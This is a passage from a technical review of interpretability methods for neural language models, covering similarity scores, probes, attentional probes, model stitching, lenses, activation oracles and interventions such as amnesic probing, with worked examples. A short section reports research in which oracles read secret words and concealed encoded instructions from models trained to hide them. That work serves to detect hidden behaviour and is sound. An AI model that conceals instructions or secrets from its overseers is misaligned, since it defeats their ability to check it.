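| Pretraining seed and layer | Accuracy of a sentiment probe | 0.829 | 0.905 | 0.890 |
| Pretraining seed and number of directions deleted | Accuracy of a sentiment probe | 0.870 | 0.751 | 0.860 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.568 | 0.462 | 0.551 |
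| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on a numerical stress test | 0.031 | 0.122 | 0.071 |

PWCCA was too sensitive to the random seed. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA was insensitive to damage to a layer. Ding and colleagues deleted directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those of lowest variance. They had to delete 97% of them before the CKA distance was larger than a change of seed would cause. By then, a sentiment probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%.

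The first two rows of the table use probing accuracy to measure function, which is awkward for anyone who turned to similarity scores because they distrusted probes. The last two rows use the whole model's accuracy on unfamiliar data, and the agreement in those rows ranges from moderate to almost none.

The *ReSi* benchmark (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a similarity measure can tell apart groups of networks trained on labels randomised to different degrees, which bears directly on the shuffled-label controls. For BERT models classifying the sentiment of film reviews, SVCCA scored 0.64 and CKA 0.59, where 1 means perfect separation. A less common measure based on aligned cosine similarity scored 0.99. SVCCA's correlation was 0.47 with differences in the models' individual predictions, but −0.08 with differences in their overall accuracy. None of the 24 measures did well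 on every test. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation for language models and found CCA-type measures weaker in general. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which used the same benchmark, lists correlations between −0.33 and 0.11 for PWCCA on the tests based on model predictions.

Similarity scores can also be high by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, generated pairs of completely unrelated random vectors and found that the scores, including SVCCA, were above zero and increased with the number of units relative to the number of samples. Reporting only the best match among many pairs of layers inflated the scores further. Their remedy is to shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that vectors from different inputs are paired, and to recompute the score many times. If $\tau$ is the value that only 5% of the shuffled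 scores exceed, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

Earlier work reported that language and image models become more alike as they grow. After calibration, this trend disappeared for SVCCA and mostly disappeared for CKA, but it remained for measures that only compare which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours.

This bias should be small in Saphra and Lopez's experiment, because 191,000 tokens far outnumber the units in their layers. Shuffling rows estimates the similarity of unrelated vectors, whereas training a tagger on shuffled labels shows how similar two networks become just from processing the same text. The shuffled-label baseline is harder to beat and more relevant here. Gröger and colleagues also warn that row shuffling assumes interchangeable samples, and neighbouring words in an article are not interchangeable.

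### Applying the method to transformers

Saphra describes how to extend the comparison to transformers. One would train a transformer to predict tags instead of words and apply SVCCA to the output of the feedforward block in each layer. One could also compare the attention weights of the two models directly, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Comparing the blocks' outputs matters because the residual stream carries the word's embedding through every layer, so two transformers with similar embeddings could appear similar throughout, whatever their later modules added. Raghu and colleagues saw a related effect in image networks with the same kind of additive connection, where layers were highly similar to the earlier layers that fed into them.

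Later research has mostly used the similarity scores without the tagger. The studies that Saphra lists include comparisons between the layers of a transformer and between a model's vectors for different languages. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-II* (2026) uses SVCCA and CKA to track the similarity between a transformer's layers during training. The work closest to the original design compares a pretrained model with a copy fine-tuned on a particular task. According to *ContraSim* (2023), Wu and colleagues found that such fine-tuning changes the top layers most. Because both copies start from the same parameters, their layers correspond, which removes the doubt about whether two separately trained networks would represent information in the same form. But the fine-tuned copy also inherits everything the language model had learned, so a layer that stays the same may already encode the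 property or may be unrelated to it.

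## Choosing a reader that matches the next module

A similarity score compares whole layers, so it is a poor measure of any single property. A probe isolates the property, but the researcher must choose how powerful to make it, and that choice can determine the result. In 2022, Pimentel and colleagues proposed giving the probe the same form as the module whose access to the information is being tested.

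### Four principles

They sorted earlier practice into three principles and added their own as a fourth:

- The linearity principle: a network's purpose is to make information linearly separable for its last layer, so probes should be linear. This view goes back to Alain and Bengio in 2016.
- The maximum information principle: a probe should estimate all the information a vector holds about a property, so it should be as complex as that requires.
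- The easy extraction principle: a probe should show how easy the information is to extract, so it should be as simple as possible without losing accuracy.
- The architectural bottleneck principle: a probe should measure how much information a given module could use, so its architecture should mirror that module.

Much of the dispute arises because these principles apply to different questions. Linear probes suit the output layer, which is itself a linear map followed by a softmax. But the vectors in earlier layers go to attention heads and feedforward blocks, and a model need not arrange information linearly for them. The maximum information principle has a different problem, which is that its own proponents' 2020 argument implies that a perfect probe would give every contextual layer the same score.

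The easy extraction principle avoids that result but leaves "easy" undefined. Some researchers measure the complexity of the probe, and others measure the number of labelled examples it needs. Kunz and Kuhlmann's results, in which the better layer depended on the number of examples, show that the definition matters.

Under the architectural bottleneck principle, "easy" means easy for a particular module, and the functions that module could compute form the family $\mathcal{V}$ in V-information. The probe for the output layer is therefore linear, as the linearity principle recommends. A probe for a very expressive module could extract nearly everything.

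A contextless probe of any size fails this standard. To match the LSTM layer that reads a static embedding, a probe would have to be a new LSTM layer with the same access to context. Pimentel and colleagues list Saphra and Lopez among the advocates of complex probes, but Saphra and Lopez's complaint about the missing context vector is closer to the architectural bottleneck principle.

### Building the attentional probe

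Pimentel and colleagues applied the principle to attention heads, the only parts of a transformer that have access to several words at once. They asked how much information about a sentence's dependency tree a head could use when computing its attention weights. Linguists use "head" for the word that another word depends on, but this report uses "parent" to avoid confusion with attention heads.

The probe starts from the frozen vectors $r_1 \dots r_n$ of a sentence's words, plus a vector $r_0$ for an artificial root, which starts as all zeros. One learned matrix turns each vector into a query and another turns it into a key. The probe compares queries with keys and converts the scores into weights:

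$$\alpha_{ij} = (r_i W_Q)\cdot(r_j W_K), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\alpha_{ij'}}}$$

This is the first half of an ordinary attention head. The matrices are the same size as the model's own, but they start from random values, and the researcher trains them on sentences with known trees. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the score for word $j$ being the parent of word $i$.

Choosing the highest-scoring parent for each word separately could produce a loop instead of a tree. The probe therefore assigns probabilities to whole trees. In a tree $a$, every word has one parent, exactly one word has the root as its parent, and there are no loops:

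$$q(a \mid r) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j)\in a} w_{ij}}{\sum_{a'} \prod_{(i,j)\in a'} w_{ij}}$$

Take "they love music", where "love" depends on the root and the other two words depend on "love". Suppose that "they" and "music" both have the vector $(1, 0)$, that "love" has $(0, 1)$, and that the root stays at $(0, 0)$. Let the matrices be

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

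Each word's query is then its own vector. The key for "love" is $(2, 0)$ and all the other keys are $(0, 0)$. The score is 2 when "they" or "music" attends to "love", and 0 in every other case. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$, the weight of "they" on "love" is $7.39/10.39 \approx 0.711$. The full set is:

| Word | Root | they | love | music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| they | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.711 | 0.096 |
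| love | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| music | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.711 | 0.096 |

For the correct tree, the product is $0.711 \times 0.250 \times 0.711 \approx 0.126$. Three words allow nine trees. Of the other eight, four have a product of about 0.017 and four a product of about 0.002, so the products for all nine add up to 0.204. The probability of the correct tree is therefore $0.126 / 0.204 \approx 0.62$.

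Listing the trees soon becomes impossible. A sentence of $n$ words has $n^{n-1}$ of them, or about $3 \times 10^{16}$ for 15 words, the average length in the English corpus. The matrix-tree theorem replaces the sum with a determinant. Write a matrix with a row for each possible parent and a column for each dependent word. Off the diagonal, enter the weights with a minus sign. On the diagonal, enter the total weight that the dependent gives to the other words. Then replace the first row with the weights on the root:

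$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 0.096 & 0.250 & 0.096 \\ -0.711 & 0.500 & -0.711 \\ -0.096 & -0.250 & 0.807 \end{pmatrix} \approx 0.204$$

This matches the sum over the nine trees. For 15 words the determinant takes only a few thousand arithmetic operations.

Training minimises the surprise at the correct tree, which is $-\log_2 0.62 \approx 0.69$ bits here. A uniform guess among nine trees would give 3.17 bits. As a stricter baseline, Pimentel and colleagues trained the same probe on vectors that represented only word positions, so the information they report excludes what typical word order already reveals.

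Earlier syntax probes used a single matrix for both purposes, which makes the scores symmetric. The score for "they" depending on "love" is then the same as the score for "love" depending on "they", and only the root scores can show which word depends on which. If the root scores are equal, as in the example, a symmetric probe can give the correct tree a probability of at most one third, because the trees with the same links but "they" or "music" as the root are just as probable.

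### What an attention head could extract

Pimentel and colleagues used a more powerful parser to arrive at their estimate of 31.2 bits per English sentence. The attentional probes recovered most of it:

| Model | Best layer | Bits extracted | Share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

The best symmetric probe for English recovered about 23 bits, so the older design had underestimated what attention could use. Probes on an untrained model with BERT's architecture fell far short of the full amount. The results for Basque, Tamil and Turkish followed the same pattern. All three models are old and small by current standards, and the figures are now useful mainly for demonstrating the method.

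These figures are estimates of what a head could extract. The probe and BERT's own heads belong to the same family of functions, but the researchers fitted the probe's matrices to labelled trees, whereas BERT learned its own from raw text. Even if the best function in that family can recover 28 bits, the one BERT learned may recover far fewer.

Pimentel and colleagues checked this by putting the weights from BERT's pretrained heads directly into the tree formula and counting how often words got the right parent. Every head did far worse than the attentional probe. This doesn't show that BERT ignores syntax either. Syntax could be spread across several heads, or a head could use syntax without reproducing a whole tree, for example by only linking verbs to their subjects.

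*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), a later comparison between models, gives another reason for caution. It tested whether models with better syntax-probe scores also do better on BLiMP, a benchmark that measures whether models prefer grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones. It reports a minimal effect for each of three syntax probes, none statistically significant. These probes were not attentional, but either kind of probe can detect information that the model doesn't use.

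The old worry about expressive probes was that they do the work themselves. Under the architectural bottleneck principle this is partly the point: if a probe with the form of an attention head can work out the tree, so could an attention head. The comparison with the untrained model also helps, because a probe that did all the work by itself should have done as well there. What remains of the worry concerns training. Pimentel and colleagues split a probe's loss on test data into four terms:

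$$\text{loss} = H(Y \mid R) + \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 + \epsilon_3$$

The first term is the uncertainty that no reader could remove. The second, $\epsilon_1$, is the error due to the probe's limited form, which is what the researcher wants to measure. The third, $\epsilon_2$, is the error from failing to find the best parameters, and $\epsilon_3$ is sampling error in the test. For a single attention head, $\epsilon_2$ should be small. For a probe as large as BERT, it could easily exceed $\epsilon_1$, and the score would mostly reflect how well the researcher had trained the probe. The principle therefore works best for small modules, although in a real model the whole remaining network has access to the vector.

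### Stitching trained networks together

The attentional probe copies a module's form but not its learned parameters. The alternative is to use trained modules as the reader and fit at most an adapter around them. The methods differ in what they fit and for what purpose:

| Reader | What the researcher fits | What stays frozen | Aim of the fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stitching | A simple layer between two networks | Both networks | Good performance on a task, or a match with the second network's vectors |
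| Logit lens | Nothing | The whole model | None |
| Tuned lens | A matrix and a constant for each layer | The whole model | A match with the model's final predictions |
| Patchscopes | Nothing, or a map between two different models | Both models | A match between the models' vectors |
| Activation oracle | Small adapters in a copy of the model | The model under study | Correct answers about the original text |
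| Natural language autoencoder | Two copies of the model | The model under study | Reconstruction of the vector from its description |

Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, feeds the lower layers of one network into the upper layers of another. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the penalty for stitching network $B$ into network $A$ after layer $\ell$ as

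$$\min_{s}\ \mathcal{L}(A_{>\ell} \circ s \circ B_{\le \ell}) - \mathcal{L}(A)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $\circ$ means that one function feeds into the next, and $s$ is the stitch, usually a linear map and the only part that is trained. Stitching raised the error by at most 3 percentage points for image classifiers that differed only in their starting values, and by at most 5 points when one network had been trained with labels and the other without. CKA gave inconsistent values for the same kinds of pairs.

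Similarity scores such as CKA average over a whole layer, so appending 1,000 random numbers to every vector lowers CKA, whereas a stitch can discard those numbers. Bansal and colleagues also stitched in an untrained network to check that the stitch was not learning the task by itself, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers. When they retrained the entire upper network instead, trained and random lower layers could give equally good results.

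Language models are harder to stitch. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, connected models of different sizes from the same family. They fitted the maps to reproduce the other model's vectors, without using its next-word loss. These are the cross-entropies on web text, in natural-log units, where lower is better:

| Pair | Smaller model | Larger model | Smaller below, larger above | Larger below, smaller above |
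|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

GPT-2 small feeding into GPT-2 medium nearly matched the small model's performance, but when the 2-billion-parameter Gemma fed into the larger one, the loss was 39% above the larger model's own. Chen and colleagues describe the stitched performance as close to that of the original models, which is generous for the Gemma pair. Still, the maps preserved much of the information that probes use. On average over eight classification datasets, a probe trained on the smaller Pythia model was about as accurate on the larger model's mapped vectors as a probe trained on the larger model directly.

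A stitch can succeed even when the two networks have learned entirely different things. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched a lower network trained only on patches of plain colour to an upper network that recognises greyscale handwritten digits with 99.0% accuracy. The stitched network classified the colours with 100% accuracy, although the images contained no digits. They then replaced the lower network with random noise around ten arbitrary points, one for each class, and again found a stitch that worked. A stitch only requires ten separable groups that a simple map can send to the regions the upper network associates with the ten digits.

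To address this problem, *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends fitting the stitch to match the second network's vectors directly, as Chen and colleagues did, instead of optimising task performance. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* addresses it by also considering which changes to the input each network ignores, and reports that this distinguishes networks that rely on different cues.

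A researcher could stitch the embeddings of Saphra and Lopez's language model into their tagger's recurrent layer. This would give the embeddings a trained reader that, unlike a contextless probe, has access to context. But a stitch fitted to the tags could succeed by sorting words according to their usual tags, even if the language model's own recurrent layer doesn't treat them that way.

### Reading with the model's own output layer

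The logit lens, which dates from 2020, requires no second network and no training. It applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to a vector from an intermediate layer:

$$\text{softmax}(x^l W_U)$$

The result is a ranking of the words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Under the architectural bottleneck principle, this is the right reader for the last layer but usually the wrong one for earlier layers, because their vectors go to attention and feedforward blocks first. Belrose and colleagues found this reader unreliable on several models. In one example with GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

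Their replacement, the tuned lens, first adjusts each layer's vector with a learned matrix $M_l$ and constant $b_l$:

$$p_l = \text{softmax}\big((x^l M_l + b_l)\,W_U\big)$$

Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final distribution and $p_l$, so it needs text but no linguistic labels. Belrose and colleagues report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that the tuned lens's predictions were substantially better than the logit lens's on models with up to 20 billion parameters. They also found that the features that most influenced the lens's output tended to influence the model's output.

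The training introduces a new problem because the lens learns to predict the computation's final result. Barez and colleagues warn that the lens may hide intermediate steps, and cite evidence that it skips them more than the logit lens does. In the extreme case, a tuned lens on the static embedding amounts to a contextless probe with the next word as its label. At best it gives the average of the model's predictions after the embedded word, and common words would rank highly even if the model had computed nothing yet.

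The two lenses can also give different results for the same vectors. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that in early layers, the tuned lens's top predictions were mostly very frequent words, whereas the logit lens's were mostly words outside the 1,000 most frequent. The logit lens probably produced rarer words because it failed to decode those layers and most of the vocabulary is rare. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that even when a lens is accurate, later layers may overwrite a top-ranked word, and the model may rely on information that never appears as one.

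The Jacobian lens, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaces the learned adjustment with one calculated from the model. It averages how a small change in a layer's vector affects the final vectors at the same and later positions:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^L_{t'}}{\partial x^l_t}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts, and the lens then applies the output layer to the adjusted vector. It produced meaningful words in layers where the logit lens produced uninterpretable ones, though its output was noisy in roughly the first third of the model. It can only detect concepts that correspond to single tokens. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that it favours features that change slowly through the text and are closely tied to the output. Part of speech changes from word to word, so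 the lens could easily miss it where a simple probe would detect it.

### Asking a model to describe a vector

Patchscopes use more of the trained model than just its output layer. The researcher takes a vector from one run and inserts it at a chosen position in a second run. The second run has a new prompt, such as "The name of the city is", which the model then continues. *Patchscopes* (2024) shows that the logit lens is a special case of this method, with particular choices of prompt, position and layer. The method needs no training when both runs use the same model, but if the models differ, the researcher fits a map from the first model's vectors to the second's.

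Activation oracles add training, so that a model can answer questions about another model's vectors. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained small adapter matrices in a copy of the model under study, which itself stayed frozen. They used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification questions, and predictions of the text before or after a vector's position. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and after its second layer the method adds the vector $v_i$ to the oracle's own vector $h_i$ at each placeholder:

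$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert\, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

This keeps the direction of $v_i$ but discards its length, so the oracle cannot recover a property encoded only in the length. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a later method that feeds vectors from every layer into the corresponding layer of the oracle. This makes the reader more similar to the modules that normally receive those vectors.

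Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that followed encoded instructions without revealing them, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

A reader can give a fluent answer that doesn't come from the vectors it was given. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined Patchscopes and an earlier method that trains a model to answer questions about vectors. They used questions from previous evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, the trained reader answered 64% correctly and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also scored 64% when given only the original text, without the vectors.

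Li and colleagues then trained a separate network to reconstruct the text from the vectors, and had an ordinary model answer from the reconstruction. The ordinary model was about as accurate as the trained reader on most of the tasks. Evidently the vectors contain enough of the input for a reader to recover the question and answer it from general knowledge. Such a reader is the natural-language version of a probe that identifies the neighbouring words and works out the grammar itself.

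To separate what the two models knew, they invented people with favourite foods, sports and so on, and taught these facts only to the model under study. When the facts fitted the stereotypes suggested by a person's name, the trained reader identified the country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. With invented names and invented facts, both methods scored zero on every attribute.

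In the reverse experiment, the reader had learned the facts and the model under study had not, yet the reader's accuracy was still between 12% and 45%. Some of that accuracy could come from guessing, because each attribute had at most ten possible answers, but guessing doesn't easily explain the higher figures. These results don't rule out reading a model's own knowledge from its vectors. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, more broadly trained oracles recovered some of the secret words, even though none of the words appeared in the prompts.

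An oracle's failure to mention a concept is no easier to interpret than a failed probe, because the vector may still contain the concept. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. Free-text answers can also be too vague to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports this problem for about half of the answers in one evaluation of released oracles.

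Natural language autoencoders don't need questions with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. They kept the model under study frozen. They trained first on text summaries, then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that made the reconstruction more accurate. The reconstructions accounted for 30–40% of the variance in the vectors after the first stage and 60–80% after reinforcement learning.

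A description can contain false statements even when it produces a good reconstruction. The descriptions made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce that rate. For example, a description might get the historical period right but name a specific source that the text never mentioned. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, and use other methods to check what the descriptions suggest.

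## Testing use by changing vectors in the running model

The attentional probe did not show whether BERT's own heads use the syntax they could extract. To test whether a model uses a linguistic property, researchers change a vector while the model is running and check whether the output changes as it should if the model uses that property.

### Decodable information that goes unused

In English, "he made dinner" can describe a completed event or one in progress. French and Spanish have a separate past tense for each. In Spanish the choice is between "hizo la comida" and "hacía la comida". Vanmassenhove, Du and Way (2017), in *Investigating 'Aspect' in NMT and SMT*, tested whether a neural translation system picks up the clues to the right tense. The system had an encoder, which turned the English sentence into vectors, and a decoder, which produced the translation from them. They labelled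 40,000 English sentences by the tense in a reference translation, fitted a logistic regression to the encoder's vectors, and compared its predictions with the system's translations. These are the results for French, on four sets of 2,000 sentences:

| Verbs in the test sentences | Always guessing the commoner tense | Probe | Translation system |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.6% | 91.0% | 79.1% |
| Each tense at least 20% of the time | 64.6% | 86.1% | 71.6% |
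| Each tense at least 30% of the time | 74.6% | 86.2% | 70.9% |
| Each tense at least 40% of the time | 72.6% | 77.1% | 67.2% |

Vanmassenhove and her co-authors concluded that the decoder loses some of the information, but the gap between probe and translation accuracy exaggerates the loss. Of the 419 translations counted as wrong in the first set, only 143 had the opposite past tense. The other 276 apparently had neither of the forms that the automatic scoring looked for. Among translations with one of the two tenses, about 92% matched the reference, which is no worse than the probe. In the second and third sets, 82% and 81% of such translations matched, compared with 86% for the probe, so the decoder probably did leave some decodable information unused there.

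*Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018), a study of Basque, similarly reports that when a recurrent network predicted the wrong word ending, its state still largely contained the information needed for the right one.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, used a more controlled design, in which they trained models on a task where the property could not help. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For tense, they selected 69,652 training pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help to distinguish the answers. They trained a comparison model on the same number of ordinary pairs, and then probed both models on sentences in which tense varied. They did the same for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object.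 With a bidirectional LSTM whose outputs they averaged over the sentence, the probe's accuracy was:

| Property | Ordinary training pairs | Pairs in which the property never varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Most of the information came from the static embeddings, which the models took from GloVe. When Ravichander and her co-authors started from random embeddings instead and trained on the full dataset, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%; guessing would give 50%. Even with random embeddings, accuracy was about the same whether tense had varied in training (63.8%) or not (63.1%).

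Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the model had to determine whether two strings started with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings as noise. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, although its accuracy was lower in smaller networks. A network can thus retain information that is useless for the task it was trained on. But the researchers did not change the vectors, so they didn't directly test whether tense affected the trained models' answers.

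### Removing a property

If a linear probe has the weight vector $\theta$, its score for a vector $h$ depends only on how far $h$ extends in the direction of $\theta$. Projection removes that part of $h$ and leaves the rest unchanged:

$$h' = \left(I - \frac{\theta\theta^{\top}}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\right)h = h - \frac{\theta \cdot h}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta$$

Suppose that a model's vectors have two entries and that a probe for grammatical number has the weights $\theta = (3, 4)$. Let the vectors of four nouns be:

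| Noun | Vector $h$ | Probe's score $\theta \cdot h$ | Vector after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| author | $(2, 1)$ | 10 | $(0.8, -0.6)$ |
| authors | $(-0.4, -2.2)$ | −10 | $(0.8, -0.6)$ |
| doctor | $(0.4, 2.2)$ | 10 | $(-0.8, 0.6)$ |
| doctors | $(-2, -1)$ | −10 | $(-0.8, 0.6)$ |

For "author", the calculation is $(2, 1) - \tfrac{10}{25}(3, 4) = (0.8, -0.6)$. After the removal, "author" and "authors" have the same vector, so nothing can recover the grammatical number from it. The vector still distinguishes authors from doctors.

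In a real model, one projection rarely removes the whole distinction between singular and plural. Training sets a classifier's weights partly to avoid noisy entries, so the weights may not point along the full difference between the two, and another classifier can use what remains. Iterative nullspace projection fits a classifier, removes its directions, fits a new classifier to the result, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common label.

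Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this procedure to BERT's final vectors and measured how well the output layer could still predict each word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Without any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words, because it could see the word it had to predict. The other results were:

| Property | Directions removed, out of 768 | Probe's accuracy | Words predicted, random directions removed | Words predicted, property removed |
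|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The clearest contrast is between the 12 part-of-speech tags and the phrase boundaries. Both are easy to decode, but only removing part-of-speech information harms word prediction. Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between how accurately the probe decodes a property and how much removing it harms word prediction, but they tested only six properties, which is too few to estimate a correlation.

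Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with each word hidden, as in BERT's training, and BERT predicted 57.0% of the words correctly. Removing the directions that encode the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy to 33.3%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 54.6%. For grammatical relations, accuracy was 4.7% after either removal, because both deleted practically the whole vector. This comparison therefore provides no evidence that grammatical relations matter for word prediction, although Elazar and colleagues list them among the properties that do.

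The kinds of errors are more convincing than the size of the drop. When part-of-speech information was removed, BERT's accuracy on hidden determiners such as "the" fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, while its accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". We would expect a model that had lost part-of-speech information to confuse function words with nouns, verbs and adjectives in this way.

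### Where BERT uses grammatical number

Predicting words draws on many properties, so it is an imprecise test of any single one. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses a task that depends on one property. It hides "goes" in "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" and checks whether BERT gives "goes" a higher probability than "go". A model needs the number of "boy" to do this reliably, because relying on the nearer noun, "keys", would favor "go".

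They used iterative projection to remove number at a single layer, either from the subject's vector or from the vector at the hidden verb. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT lost:

| Layer | Number removed from the subject | Number removed at the hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (static embedding) | 32 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
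| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions lowered the score by 6 points at the subject's static embedding, 3 at the verb's, and at most 1 anywhere else. The top row shows that a contextless probe can find an encoding that the model uses, because deleting grammatical number from the noun's static embedding, before any attention, did as much harm as deleting it at any later layer.

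The results also show that a property can become decodable at a different layer from the one where the model depends on it. The hidden verb starts with the same placeholder embedding in every sentence, so a probe on that embedding finds no information about the verb's grammatical number. By the middle layers, a probe can read the number almost perfectly. Yet removing this information from the verb's vector at layer 7 or 8 has no effect, presumably because later layers can retrieve it again from other words.

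BERT encodes grammatical number differently in nouns and in verbs. Lasri and colleagues found that removing the verb directions from the subject did no harm, nor did removing the noun directions from the hidden verb. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together decoded number almost perfectly from both. Removing its directions harmed the subject's encoding but had little effect at the verb, so the probe was decoding verb number from directions that BERT barely used.

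Lasri and colleagues also set selected attention weights to zero to see how grammatical number gets from the subject to the verb. Performance fell by about 10 points at most when they blocked the verb's attention to the subject, but by up to 40 when they blocked every word's attention to it. The drop was largest when the block covered layers 2 to 8. Much of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words.

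### Correcting a vector with a probe

Removing an encoding shows whether a model needs it. Changing the encoding's value is a more specific test, because the experimenter can predict which way the output should move.

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues did this with a two-layer LSTM language model in *Under the Hood* (2018). The model gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one in 78.1% of a set of difficult sentences, and in 70.7% of nonsense versions made by swapping in random words of the same grammatical type. They trained probes to predict the number of the main verb from the LSTM's vectors at each word. On the upper layer's output, the probe was right 90% of the time in sentences where the LSTM later got the verb right, but only 62% in sentences where it got the verb wrong. The difference was already present at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared.

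They therefore intervened just after the subject. Normally, training a probe means changing its weights to reduce its error. They kept the weights fixed and changed the LSTM's vector instead, using the gradient of the probe's error. For a probe that gives the singular a probability $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, a step of size $\eta$ is

$$h' = h - \eta\,(p - y)\,w$$

where $y$ is 1 for a singular subject and 0 for a plural one. Take $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, $b = 0$ and $h = (-1, 0.5)$. The score is $-0.2$, so the probe gives the singular a probability of 0.45. If the subject is in fact singular, a step with $\eta = 1$ adds $0.55\,w$, which gives $h' = (-0.67, 0.94)$. The score rises to 0.35 and the probability to 0.59. The LSTM then continues through the sentence from the corrected vector.

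Giulianelli and colleagues report that changing the vectors greatly increased the language model's accuracy. This is good evidence that the later computation depends on the information the probe reads. Changing the vectors this way isn't a practical way to improve the model, because the formula needs the correct grammatical number as an input.

The same study found that a probe trained on vectors at the subject did poorly a few words later, and vice versa. Probes trained on the words in between worked well on one another's vectors. The LSTM apparently changes how it stores number after the subject, so a correction that works at one word could fail at the next.

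### Exchanging a property between two sentences

An interchange intervention takes the new value from another sentence instead of calculating it from a probe. The model first processes a source sentence, and the researcher saves a vector from that run. The model then processes a base sentence, and at the corresponding point the researcher replaces part of its vector with the same part of the saved one:

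$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + Q^{\top}Q\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

The rows of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the part to exchange. Multiplying the difference between the two vectors by $Q^{\top}Q$ keeps only the component within that part, so the rest of the base vector stays the same.

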